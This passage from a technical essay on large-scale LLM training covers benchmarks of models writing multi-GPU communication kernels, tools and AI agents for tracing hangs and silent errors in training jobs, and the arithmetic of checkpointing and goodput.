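Most of GPT-5.5's correct kernels ran faster than the original programs, but the originals were fairly easy to beat. According to Together AI, over 90% of the originals ran at less than half the speed the hardware allows.

The weaker models' code mostly didn't compile, while the stronger models' kernels more often gave wrong results or deadlocked. Together AI concludes that the hard part is reasoning about how ranks coordinate, how data is divided and the order in which collectives run.

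The models also used few of the available methods for sending data. Almost all their kernels relied on the GPU's copy engine, which suits large blocks, or on ordinary load and store instructions. They rarely used the tensor memory accelerator (TMA), a unit that moves tiles while threads do other work, or the NVLink switches' ability to add up data in transit. Sul and colleagues had found that the choice of method can change the speed sevenfold.

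Together AI says the models did best on patterns common in open-source code, including basic collectives, context parallelism and tensor-parallel matrix multiplications. Its results support this only in part. Each of the top three models solved 7 of the 12 context-parallel tasks at the first attempt, but no model solved more than 3 of the 17 tensor-parallel tasks, even with three attempts. On the tasks for sharded training, the method in the 140 GB example, GPT-5.5 solved 3 of 9 at the first attempt and 4 of 9 with three attempts.

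The researchers then ran Gemini 3 Pro as an agent that could read the code repository, compile its kernels, run tests, measure speed and revise. It solved 35 tasks, compared with 24 on the first attempt and 30 with three attempts, and 26 of its kernels were faster than the original. The agent mainly fixed syntax errors, wrong array shapes and simple crashes, and it stopped improving after about 20 rounds.

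Some of the kernels were still useful. For example, one step in NVIDIA's NeMo-RL training software computes word probabilities from a vocabulary split across GPUs. The original program first gathers the full vocabulary on every GPU. Gemini's kernel instead reads the parts directly from the other GPUs as it computes, and it ran up to 2.06 times as fast on four H100s. The researchers knew of no public optimized version of this step.

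### CommBench

*CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of communication code. Its 101 tasks include collectives, transfers between two devices, exchanges between experts in mixture-of-experts models, kernels that combine communication with computation, and supporting functions such as setting up connections. The model fills in the missing parts of a source file, and the benchmark compares the speed of the completed code with that of code written by experts or taken from production software. The tests ran on a node with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, on NVIDIA GH200 nodes connected by InfiniBand, and on AMD MI325X nodes connected by Ethernet.

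| Model | Correct | Correct and at least 95% of expert speed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.4% | 30.7% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.6% | 25.7% | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.7% | 20.8% | $0.21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.7% | 18.8% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 29.7% | 17.8% | $0.63 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 26.7% | 15.8% | $0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.8% | 12.9% | $0.02 |

These results are for one attempt. Because GPT-5.5 cost seven to nine times as much as its two closest rivals, Ma and colleagues also compared the three at about equal spending. GPT-5.5 still had one attempt, while Gemini and Claude could revise their code over several rounds using compiler errors, test failures and speed measurements. Gemini's share of correct programs rose to 66.3% and Claude's to 61.4%, both above GPT-5.5's 57.4%. Their correct programs were also slightly faster than the expert code on average, while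 GPT-5.5's ran at 81% of the expert code's speed. GPT-5.5 might have improved as much with the same number of rounds.

DeepSeek solved all the NCCL tasks at the first attempt. Five rounds raised its overall score from 20 tasks to 42, but it still solved none of the tasks for MSCCL++, a specialized communication library from Microsoft, and only 4% of those for ThunderKittens, a research library for GPU kernels.

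### Missing skill or missing knowledge

The models may have scored low because they are bad at coordinating several GPUs, or because they were working with unfamiliar libraries and little feedback. A kernel benchmark would not reveal either problem, but an engineer can fix the second by giving the model documentation and a way to test its code.

Ma and colleagues attribute many of the failures to missing knowledge, and their examples are convincing. One task asked models to use MSCCL++ for a fast exchange between all GPUs in a node. All seven wrote code that failed to compile because it used invented function names or the wrong header files, so their algorithms were never tested. Compiler errors can identify a function that doesn't exist without showing how to use the right one. Another task needed two ThunderKittens kernels of fewer than ten lines each, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude had enough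 knowledge of the library to write them.

In *CUCo*, Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a model better support. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model than the Claude in either benchmark, and supplied documentation for NCCL's newest functions, a working example, advice on strategy and a description of the hardware. The model wrote a correct program in two or three tries, then searched for faster versions. On four tasks, within and between nodes with A100 GPUs, its programs ran up to 1.57 times as fast as conventional NCCL code. The model calls cost about $5 to $11 per task.

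Feedback helped much less without the structured search. On one task, 20 rounds of simple repeated prompting reduced the time from 144 to 142 milliseconds, while the full system reached 118 milliseconds in three rounds. People had also designed the search and listed the choices the model could make, such as how a GPU learns that a transfer has finished. CUCo therefore shows that the model could write this code with expert guidance, but not that it could have planned the work alone.

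There is also good evidence of a missing skill. Gemini had a repository, a compiler and tests in ParallelKernelBench, but it stopped improving with more than half the tasks unsolved. In the talk *Can LLMs Write Fast Multi-GPU Kernels?*, Arora (2026), one of the benchmark's developers, reports that models struggled to choose between designs even when the prompt explained the principles. The talk doesn't give scores with and without the explanation, so it is hard to tell how much difference it made.

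One of the CommBench tasks that every model failed suggests that the difficulty starts inside a single GPU. The task required some threads to produce data while others waited for it at a barrier. Ma and colleagues treat it as a test of recall of rarely used instructions, which fits the four weaker models, since they got the instructions wrong. But GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini all made the same coordination mistake of letting the waiting threads run before the producing ones. GPT-5.5's kernel deadlocked, and the other two gave wrong results. A kernel benchmark with more tasks like this would be a better test of skill in distributed work than one made up mostly of matrix multiplications and simple fusions.

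Missing knowledge and too few attempts probably explain most of the first-attempt failures in CommBench. Coordination problems probably explain more of those in ParallelKernelBench, where models had to design a whole kernel and often got it to compile. Running either benchmark with full documentation and a strong agent would better separate the two explanations, but nobody has done this.

The benchmarks also give some evidence that kernel skill and communication skill rise together. GPT-5.5 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on both benchmarks at the first attempt, as it was on Yang and colleagues' single-GPU operators. But this is only one pair of models, and Claude moved ahead on CommBench when it got more rounds.

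OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models that led these benchmarks, and there appear to be no published results for their successors on either benchmark. The scores are therefore poor evidence of what current models can do. Claude Opus 5.5 has tuned a 64-GPU training job and written record-setting kernels for single GPUs, so it would probably do better than Opus 4.7. Neither task required it to write communication code, so how much better is unknown.

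### Communication code and the rest of the cluster

Even a perfect score on both benchmarks would show skill in only part of the work of moving data in a training job. Both score each program in isolation, as Oliaro and colleagues point out, but in a real job the program shares the GPU and its links with the rest of the model.

CUCo shows why this matters. In one layer of a mixture-of-experts model, Claude's code took about 1.0 millisecond to send tokens to their experts, twice as long as DeepEP, an expert-written library. But the whole layer took 7.4 milliseconds with Claude's code and 8.4 with DeepEP, mainly because Claude's code sent tokens while the GPU was processing those that didn't need to move. An expert could have built the same overlap with DeepEP. A benchmark that timed only the transfer would have ranked DeepEP first, even though the layer ran faster with Claude's code.

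The survey *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (2026) describes engineers designing schedules for a particular network, adjusting settings while the training job runs, and coordinating communication with computation, as well as choosing between a ring and a tree. Most of this work involves deciding how to use existing code. In the running example, that includes choosing which ranks share a node and checking that all eight network cards carry traffic.

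The best plan can also change during a run. Suppose one card in a node slows to half speed. If it still has to bring in an eighth of the data, the 140 GB gather takes 0.61 seconds, twice as long as before, and all 64 GPUs wait. If the other seven cards take over some of its share, the gather takes 0.33 seconds. *MCCL* (2026) describes a library that measures the links during training and makes such adjustments automatically. The prototype switches to a new plan in about 12 milliseconds, and in simulations of training with partly failing hardware, jobs finished up to five times as fast as with a fixed plan.

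## Tracing faults that are silent, remote or hard to repeat

Some faults are harder to deal with than a slow network card. A job may stop without a useful error message, or keep running while it trains the wrong model. The engineer then has to find the rank, chip or line of code responsible, and the first symptom often points to the wrong one.

### What kernel work teaches about wrong results

Kernel engineers learn early that a correct program can give slightly different answers each time it runs. Computers round after every floating-point operation, so the result of a sum depends on the order in which the numbers are added. In 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

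GPU threads often finish in a different order from one run to the next. When many threads add to the same number in memory, they usually use atomic operations, which make each addition finish before the next one starts. No addition gets lost, but the order can vary, which can change the last digits of the total. Without atomic operations, the program has a race condition, meaning its result depends on timing. Two threads might both read 5, add 1 and write back 6, when the total should be 7.

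Engineers compare a kernel's output with that of a slower program they trust and allow a small difference for rounding, as KernelBench does. This test catches most wrong kernels, but it can miss a race condition that corrupts a few numbers on rare inputs.

### What a cluster takes away

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a race of this kind in a ByteDance training run on about a thousand GPUs. The fault had been in PyTorch's own kernel for seven years, in the backward pass of the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors. When a batch contained a rare pattern of tokens, the kernel corrupted a few numbers on one GPU. The next forward pass read the corrupted weights and spread the error to other GPUs. At the first affected step, the loss differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001.

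An alert about the size of the gradients came after more than 3,000 training steps. Engineers then spent five days switching kernels and settings without finding the cause. In reruns, the symptom appeared at different steps and in different layers. They searched the forward pass where the symptom appeared, but the cause was a race condition in the previous step's backward pass.

The engineers could have run the kernel alone on one GPU thousands of times in seconds and compared each result with a trusted one. A thousand-GPU run is too expensive to repeat often, and nobody has a trusted value for what its loss should be at step 3,081.

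Some faults are hard to reproduce. *Mycroft* describes another ByteDance job, in which a GPU became defective and all ranks stopped almost at once without an error. The job failed ten minutes later, when a timer ran out. Standard hardware tests found nothing, and engineers reproduced the fault only after training a small model on several machines for more than six hours. A rerun on fewer machines may not reproduce a fault at all. One hardware fault appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not in a repeat on 512, because the faulty machine was not among them.

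### How one rank stops a job

Suppose all 64 ranks in the running example belong to one group, and rank 17 gets stuck loading data:

1. Each CPU normally queues work for its GPU ahead of time. Rank 17's CPU is stuck, so it doesn't queue the next all-reduce.
2. The other 63 GPUs start the all-reduce and wait for rank 17. Monitoring tools may show them as fully busy.
3. Their CPUs keep queuing work until they need a result from the GPU, and then they wait too.
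4. On every rank, a PyTorch thread called the watchdog checks whether collectives finish in time. After ten minutes by default, the watchdog on one of the waiting ranks reports a timeout and stops the job.

Rank 17 never queued the all-reduce, so it has no unfinished operation to report. This is why, according to PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, the rank that first reports a timeout is rarely the one that caused it. The error message gives the type and size of the collective but not the code that started it. The ranks may also have gone out of step earlier, in which case that collective is the wrong place to look.

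When a training job combines several kinds of parallelism, the stall spreads from group to group. A stuck rank stops its tensor-parallel group, which stops the neighboring pipeline stages and then the other copy of the model. At ByteDance, such a stall can reach the whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds.

In Meta's experience, almost all these timeouts come from ranks that are out of step, so waiting longer doesn't help. More than 60% start on the CPU side. For example, one rank may run out of data an iteration before the others, or take much longer to compile the model. An error handler may catch an exception on one rank and continue, so that rank no longer makes the same calls as the others. Another 20–30% come from network or hardware faults. The rest come mostly from kernels that hang and collectives with wrong arguments. Three of the four training frameworks in Meta's figures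 are for recommendation systems, so the shares for language models may differ.

### The flight recorder

PyTorch's flight recorder keeps a list of recent collectives on each rank. Each entry includes the type of collective, the size and type of its data, the code that called it, its number within the group, and whether the GPU has started or finished it. When a watchdog reports a timeout, a signal sent over a separate network connection makes every rank save its list, even ranks that are stuck.

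The program fr_trace then matches the entries by group and number and reports where the ranks' entries differ. The kind of difference narrows down the cause.

| What the records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One rank never queued the collective | Its CPU was stuck or took another path through the code, or an earlier kernel hung |
| Ranks queued different collectives, or the same type from different lines of code | The ranks took different paths through the code |
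| Data sizes or types differ | The program passed wrong arguments |
| All ranks started the collective and none finished | The network failed |

The records often leave several explanations open. If a rank is missing, the engineer also needs to know what its CPU was doing, which requires another tool. In one case at Meta, the stuck GPUs were all in an all-to-all collective, but the recorded lines of code showed that they were split between two consecutive ones. Wrong input sizes had let some ranks finish the first early and move on to the second while the others were still waiting.

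### Meta's debugging agent

fr_trace finds the disagreement quickly, but explaining it can take hours, days or weeks. *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts* (Liu, Wu and Thakore, 2026) describes how Meta gives this work to an AI agent that follows a set procedure. In a typical case it gives, a job times out during all-reduce number 812.

The agent first sorts the ranks by how far they got. Most are waiting at collective 812, a few are still at 811, and one has stopped queuing collectives. The agent then works backward to the earliest point where the ranks diverge. They match up to the end of one training step, but in the next step the rank that stopped queuing never reaches the gradient exchange.

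Next, the agent reads the code around that point and looks for a condition that can differ between ranks. Here the function can end a step early if a local stopping condition is met or if it catches an exception. The agent then suggests two or three small additions to the code to confirm the explanation, such as a check that all ranks have made the same decision. An engineer reviews the diagnosis and writes the fix, which here is to make all ranks stop together.

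This use of AI is promising because the records are easy to search and the code varies too much for fixed rules. Liu and colleagues report that it has worked well at Meta, but they give no success rate, and their example is illustrative rather than a particular incident. The agent also starts with a good procedure, so it is hard to say how often it would have found the earliest disagreement by itself.

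Kernel benchmarks test writing kernels, which is a different skill from tracing faults. Several models wrote multi-GPU kernels that deadlocked in ParallelKernelBench, but a model that makes such mistakes could still recognize them from good records. Another model might write correct kernels but be poor at diagnosis, since writing a kernel doesn't require working out why dozens of GPUs are waiting.

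### Finding slow and stuck ranks with fixed rules

Much of this work doesn't need a language model. Ant Group and ByteDance run monitoring systems that use fixed rules to find the faulty rank.

*CCL-D* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Ant Group has run for a year on a cluster of 4,000 GPUs. It counts the pieces of data each rank has sent and received within a collective. If the job hangs and one rank never entered the collective, that rank is the suspect. If all ranks entered and all are stuck, the suspect is the one that sent or received the least.

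For slowdowns, CCL-D has to tell a late rank from a slow network. It compares the longest and shortest times that any rank recorded for a collective, *T*max and *T*min, with the normal time, *T*base:

*P* = (*T*max − *T*min) / (*T*max − *T*base)

Suppose a collective normally takes 10 milliseconds. If one rank arrives late, it might record 11 milliseconds while the others record up to 50, so *P* is 39/40, or about 0.98. If the network is slow, all ranks might record between 46 and 50 milliseconds, so *P* is 4/40, or 0.1. When *P* is above about 0.6, CCL-D classifies the fault as slow computation and picks the rank with the shortest time. When *P* is below about 0.4, it picks the rank that sends or receives data most slowly.

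Slow computation accounted for 82% of the slowdowns at Ant Group and slow communication for only 11%, so an engineer who sees long collectives should usually suspect a late rank before the network. Hardware faults caused 29% of the hangs, close to Meta's figure for network and hardware faults.

In the month before Ant Group introduced CCL-D, engineers took an average of 47 hours to trace each of four hangs and 74 hours to trace each of four slowdowns. In a month with CCL-D, the system traced 18 hangs in about 6 minutes each and 10 slowdowns in about 2 minutes each. The comparison covers few cases from different months, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. CCL-D identifies only the rank and the probable type of fault, so an engineer may still have to find out why that rank was slow.

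*Mycroft* works in a similar way at ByteDance. Because a stall spreads so fast, the system monitors at most ten ranks and examines the others only when it detects a problem. It compares how much data each GPU has prepared with how much the network card has sent. The network is the likely cause if the GPU has prepared more than the card has sent, and the GPU is the likely cause if the card has sent everything but the transfer is still incomplete. *Mycroft* detected problems within 15 seconds in 90% of cases and found the responsible GPUs within 20 seconds in 60%. ByteDance uses it alongside the flight recorder and a tool that shows what each CPU is doing. If those two find nothing, the fault is probably inside the communication library.

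*Flare* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of problems on a cluster of more than 6,000 GPUs at Ant Group. It reports 127 errors and 135 slowdowns in 3,047 jobs over three months. When a collective hangs, Flare attaches a debugger to the stuck kernels and uses the GPUs' registers to find how many steps each has completed. This takes about five minutes at most, while testing all the links takes half an hour or more.

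More than half of the slowdowns (78) were regressions, in which a change to the code or settings made a job slower from the start. These are easy to miss because there is no sudden drop in speed. One of Flare's signals is the delay between the CPU queuing a kernel and the GPU starting it. In a healthy job, the CPU queues kernels well ahead of the GPU, so the delay is long. If something keeps interrupting the CPU, the delay shrinks.

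In one job on 256 GPUs, a developer had left on a timer that made the CPU repeatedly wait for the GPU. Turning it off raised MFU from 41.4% to 42.5%, a gain too small to notice from throughput on a busy cluster. Among 113 jobs in one week, Flare flagged 11 regressions, of which 9 were real. Running Flare slowed language-model training by 0.43%.

Fixing another regression required knowledge of both clusters and kernels. A team moved an 80-billion-parameter model from FSDP to Megatron-LM with 4-way tensor parallelism, which split a weight matrix of width 33,936 into four parts of width 8,484. The GPU's matrix units handle that width poorly, and the multiplication ran 65% slower. Engineers wrote a kernel that pads the width to 8,512, and MFU rose from 27% to 36%. Someone with kernel experience would understand the fix right away, but would first have to trace the slowdown to the new way of splitting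 the model.

### Comparing two runs bit by bit

A silent error changes what a job computes without stopping it, and monitoring speed doesn't reveal it. Engineers usually plot the loss of the suspect run against that of a run they trust, such as one with older software. But the loss combines the results of millions of operations, so small errors don't show up in it, and a visible difference doesn't show where the error began.

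OpGuard instead compares the results of individual operations across two runs and requires them to match exactly. They can match only if both runs do their arithmetic in the same order, so OpGuard fixes the random numbers, the order of the data, the choice of library kernels and the order in which collectives add numbers. It doesn't control the timing of threads, and it treats any result that changes with timing as a sign of a bug. This standard is stricter than the usual one for kernels, which allows small differences from atomic additions.

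To compare the two runs, OpGuard first finds operations that both perform, such as attention or normalization, even if the two programs use different kernels for them. During the runs, it calculates a short fingerprint of each operation's inputs and outputs, since storing all the data would make training about 3,000 times slower. Finally, it lines up the two lists of fingerprints and reports the first operation where they differ.

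Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance used OpGuard on 20 faults that simpler methods had not explained. In each case, it found either the faulty operation or the first one to use its output. Tracing the embedding bug took 15 minutes instead of five days. In another case, a hardware fault changed a single bit and sent a token to the wrong group of experts, causing an array-shape error some 30 operations later. Engineers had spent 14 days on this fault, and with OpGuard they needed 30 minutes. The shorter times are engineers' rough estimates, but a mistake of a few minutes would hardly change the comparison.

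When the researchers removed the controls on randomness and ordering and allowed differences of up to 0.001, OpGuard located only 7 of the 20 faults exactly. A tolerance that works well for testing one kernel can hide the start of an error that later spreads through a training run.

Kernel knowledge helps with many of these faults once someone has found them. Of 11 cases with detailed records, three were races or missing barriers inside kernels, and two more came from GPU work running in the wrong order. The fixes were usually shorter than ten lines. Finding the right kernel took more effort, and kernel benchmarks don't test that skill.

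OpGuard can also run throughout a job in a mode that adds about 1% to the step time. It found 21 machines that produced wrong results although they had passed their manufacturers' tests. The mode that engineers normally use for debugging adds 25–45%. Both runs must also have the same inputs, and if the fault doesn't recur in the rerun, there is nothing to compare.

### Testing the parts of a run before it starts

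A new model may have no earlier run to compare with. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's solution, which is to test each part of a training job separately. An AI agent runs the tests and traces the failures. In September and October 2026, it tested 13 combinations of three training frameworks and five mixture-of-experts models. The recommended setups for these models use 1 to 16 nodes, each with eight B200 GPUs.

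Each test compares one part of the job with a reference that doesn't come from the code under test. To test saving and converting a model, Plumbline trains for one step with a learning rate of zero, so the exported weights must be identical to the originals. To test loading, it first fills every weight with an invalid value, so any weight the program fails to load is easy to see.

The test of the model's layers is closer to kernel testing. Plumbline runs one training step on the GPUs and the same step in the model's official code on a CPU. For each part of the model, such as attention, it compares the gradients *g* with the reference gradients *g*ref:

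*s* = ‖*g* − *g*ref‖ / ‖*g*ref‖

The test fails if *s* is more than four times the normal noise. Plumbline measures this noise by repeating an unchanged run and by running the reference in both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and it uses the larger difference. In the runs that Wen and colleagues examined, error stayed below 3.5 times the noise when there was no known fault and was at least 4.35 times the noise when a known fault made the test fail. The limit of four separated these cases by a small margin.

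Plumbline also runs whole training jobs, including runs of 100 steps on each of three kinds of data. These convergence checks test whether each job follows its recipe and trains stably to the end.

The agent and its tests found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the convergence checks. These checks were the first to find 21 of the 61 problems, but only one of the 21 was silent. Tests of individual parts were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems.

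| What went wrong | Problems | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| A layer failed when split across GPUs, given several documents at once or run with another kernel | 14 | 6 |
| The training text or the choice of tokens to learn from differed from the official version | 12 | 11 |
| Converting the model to another format changed it | 10 | 5 |
| The job failed only at certain sequence lengths | 9 | 1 |
| Weight updates were lost or wrong | 7 | 4 |
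| A resumed job didn't match its checkpoint | 5 | 5 |
| A job on several nodes hung or didn't start | 4 | 0 |

One of these errors would have made a model useless. When the software loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of one weight matrix in each of the 32 experts. The matrices are square, so the swap didn't change their shapes. Training started with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the convergence checks, which don't test how high the loss is. In another case, the software left out the token that ends a reply, so GLM-5.3-Flash didn't learn when to stop.

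Some problems came from splitting the model across GPUs. With 8-way tensor parallelism, certain weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times the correct gradient because the software summed the ranks' contributions twice. Testing a kernel on one GPU would not reveal this error.

Others were rounding errors that a kernel engineer would recognize. One recipe stored weights only in 16-bit precision and used a learning rate of 0.000005. Near 0.02, neighboring numbers in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.000005 leaves the weight unchanged after rounding. In the test, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same, while the loss looked normal. Plumbline recalculates weight updates separately. ATTUNE lacked this kind of check when it missed nine faults in weight updates.

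Kernel knowledge would help much less with problems in the training text, format conversion and resumed jobs, which together account for 27 of the 61 problems and 21 of the 32 silent ones. Finding these problems takes careful comparison of files, settings and saved states, but almost no knowledge of how a GPU does arithmetic.

### What the agent did and what it was given

The agent chose which tests to run and in what order, launched the jobs, read the code and proposed explanations and fixes. It noticed four of the problems, including the swapped matrices in gpt-oss-20b, before any test on a GPU, mostly by reading the code.

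Fixed rules that the agent couldn't change determined whether a test had passed. People had approved the tests and the procedures for launching jobs and recording results. A second agent reconstructed each finding from the raw records. A human reviewer set the task, approved the plan, decided on important changes and confirmed every problem. The reviewer also decided what to do next when no remaining explanation could be tested with a single job.

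Plumbline found a cause and a fix or workaround for each of the 61 problems, and traced 50 of them to the code responsible. This is the best evidence so far that an AI agent can diagnose problems in real training software. But the results don't separate the agent's contribution from that of the tests and the reviewer. The agent may also have had help from public bug reports, since Amazon was the first to raise only 8 of the 42 problems that developers had fixed or been told about.

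### An eight-node failure that fit on one node

In one of the diagnoses, the agent traced a failure on eight nodes to a single operation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had trained normally on texts of a few hundred tokens, but with texts of up to 4,914 tokens, the job ran out of memory in its first backward pass. Every rank in the last pipeline stage had tried to allocate hundreds of gigabytes at once, and the logs didn't show which operation was responsible.

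The job had pipeline stages and traffic between nodes, so the error could have had many causes. But a request that large, and one that grew with the length of the text, suggested an operation whose memory use grows faster than its input. The agent ran Plumbline's layer test with long texts on a single node and got the same error in about three minutes. The error also appeared with other ways of splitting the model, which ruled out the pipeline and the network.

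Reading the code led to the sparse attention layer, in which each token looks at only some of the others. The forward pass picks out the entries that each token needs. The backward pass, however, created an array with room for every token paired with every entry. For *b* texts of *L* tokens, with *n* entries per text and 512 numbers of 2 bytes per entry, the array takes

(*b* × *L*) × (*b* × *n*) × 512 × 2 bytes

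For four texts of 4,914 tokens, an array with one entry per token would need about 396 GB, more than twice the memory of a B200. A small CPU run confirmed that the backward pass creates this array. With the memory allocator's rounding included, the formula for its size matched all 16 logged requests exactly. Finding the cause took one test of about half a node-hour.

An engineer who writes attention kernels would have a good chance of guessing this cause, since it is in the backward pass of a single operation. The important decision was to test on one node with long texts before changing the pipeline. Plumbline already had a test for long texts, which made that decision easier.

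### Diagnosing faults in other distributed systems

No comparable benchmark measures how well models diagnose faults in training jobs. The closest is *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 120 real faults from 11 distributed systems. The faults come mainly from storage, coordination and stream-processing software. The agent receives a bug report, any attached logs and the code from before the fix, and has to identify the blocks of code that caused the fault.

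| Model | Correct files found | Correct blocks found | Correct lines found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 72.6% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 71.8% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 57.7% |

The differences between these three models are too small to rank them. All three usually found the right file but were less reliable at finding the exact cause. They also flagged a lot of code that was not at fault. Only 46% of the blocks that GPT-6 Astra named were correct.

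Among faults without a usable stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to an error, GPT-6 Astra found 95% of the blocks when the report named the faulty function, but 66% when the report named none of the faulty code. A timeout in a training job is more like the vaguer reports, at least until the flight recorder adds the missing details. On 12% of the faults, GPT-6 Astra's results also varied noticeably between attempts.

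Jiang and colleagues found that agents often settled on an early explanation and didn't reconsider it. Of the 124 runs they analyzed, only 21% ended with a diagnosis outside the first two source files the agent opened. Most of these runs used older models, so newer ones may be better at reconsidering. For one fault, agents opened the log containing the crucial error in both successful and failed runs. In the successful runs they searched it for "Exception", while in the others they looked at particular lines or searched for a different topic.

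Meta's procedure should reduce this problem because it makes the agent find the earliest disagreement before reading any code. Plumbline's tests also help, by quickly showing the agent when an explanation is wrong. Agents that write kernels usually get such a test after every change, but the agents in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark often had no quick way to check a diagnosis before submitting it.

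## Keeping a long run going when hardware fails

Finding a faulty machine is only useful if the run can continue without it. Training engineers therefore have to decide in advance how often to save the run's state, how many spare machines to keep and what to do when a machine fails.

In the running example, one stopped GPU halts all 64, so the job's reliability depends on every GPU. If identical parts fail independently, the mean time between failures of the whole equals that of one part divided by the number of parts, according to *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013). A large cluster can therefore fail several times a day even if each GPU runs for years between failures on average.

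### How often large runs stop

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of that run. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to upgrade firmware, and the other 419 were unexpected. The mean time between unexpected interruptions was

54 × 24 / 419 ≈ 3.1 hours

About 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. GPUs and their memory accounted for 268 interruptions, software bugs for 54, and network switches and cables for 35.

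This is one interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours. At the same rate, one GPU would average 5.8 years between interruptions and 64 GPUs would average 33 days. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 110 days, so the engineer can expect about three interruptions.

Failure rates recorded in newer runs are within a factor of two of this rate. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers training a 102-billion-parameter model on 480 B200s. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 6,144 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives the failure rate of a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

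| Run | GPUs | Hours between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 | 51,000 |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.6 | 83,000 |
| Reflection AI | 6,144 | 4.7 | 29,000 |
| Lablup | 480 | 56 | 27,000 |

The companies count interruptions differently, and the figures for the later Meta job are based on an assumed 8 GPUs per server. At these rates, the running example would stop every 18 to 54 days.

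Dividing by the number of GPUs may overestimate the time between failures on very large clusters. At the later Meta job's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues put the actual figure at 18 minutes.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving checkpoints more often takes up more of a job's time but reduces the work lost in each failure. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation of the best interval.

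Let *C* be the time that training pauses for each checkpoint, *T* the time between checkpoints and *M* the mean time between failures. Saving takes a share *C*/*T* of the run. A failure comes halfway through an interval on average, so it destroys *T*/2 of work, and this happens once every *M*. The share of time lost is

*L* = *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The loss is smallest where its derivative, −*C*/*T*² + 1/(2*M*), is zero, which gives

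*T* = √(2*CM*)

At this interval, saving and redoing lost work take equal time, together a fraction √(2*C*/*M*) of the total. With a 60-second pause and Llama 3's 3.1 hours between failures, the best interval is about 19 minutes and the job loses about 10% of its time. If each restart took 10 minutes, the job would lose another 5%.

A rough estimate of the failure rate is good enough, because the share of time lost changes slowly near the best checkpoint interval. Doubling that interval raises the loss from 10% to 13%. Shortening the pause for each checkpoint helps much more. With a 5-second pause, the best interval is under 6 minutes and the loss is 3%. Meta reports that more than 90% of Llama 3's training time was effective, so its checkpoints probably paused training for well under a minute.

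A checkpoint delays training only while it pauses the GPUs, because a server can copy the training state to CPU memory and write it to storage while the GPUs keep working. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that saves a checkpoint at every step. Each rank copies its slice of the state to its own server's CPU memory and to another server's when the links are idle. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, this paused each step for at most 0.04 seconds and lowered MFU by less than 1%. Ordinary checkpoints at every step lowered MFU by more than half.

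For the running example, the formula gives an interval of 5.1 hours and a loss of 0.65% even with a 60-second pause, so ByteDance's method would gain almost nothing.

Lablup compared the formula with practice. Each checkpoint paused the job for about 18 seconds, and there was one interruption every 56 hours, so the best interval was 45 minutes. The team saved every 134 minutes for most of the run and lost 2.2% of its running time instead of 1.3%. Reloading the checkpoint and data after an interruption took 33 minutes on average, which used another 1%.

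The formula assumes that someone notices a fault right away. If a silent error goes unnoticed for longer than the checkpoint interval, the latest checkpoint contains the error too, so Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping more than one. After the embedding bug at ByteDance, only a checkpoint more than 3,000 steps old would have been clean.

### Goodput

Goodput is the share of a job's time spent making training progress that is kept. Time spent detecting failures, restarting and repeating lost steps lowers goodput. An engineer needs it alongside MFU, which doesn't account for these losses.

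Reflection AI's run lasted 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when the cluster was used for other work. It recovered from 103 interruptions and had a goodput of 77%. Before the last fifth of the steps, the team relaunched the job with new alert thresholds, a different checkpoint frequency and better detection of hardware faults. Goodput then rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. That has the same effect as making every step 26% faster, the speedup Amazon's agent achieved on the 70B job by changing the recipe. The relaunched job ran for only 3.4 days, so luck may explain part of the gain.

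Even this measure leaves out some of the effect of a failure. After a restart, training resumed in a median of 9.7 minutes, but MFU took 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal level. In 19 cases, the job crashed again before returning to full speed. These slow periods brought average MFU down to 18%, from 21% in steady running.

At 100,000 GPUs, restarting the whole job becomes impractical. Salpekar and colleagues found that recovery took up to 10 minutes, partly because setting up the connections between GPUs took 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute recovery would leave only 8 minutes, or 44% of the time, for training.

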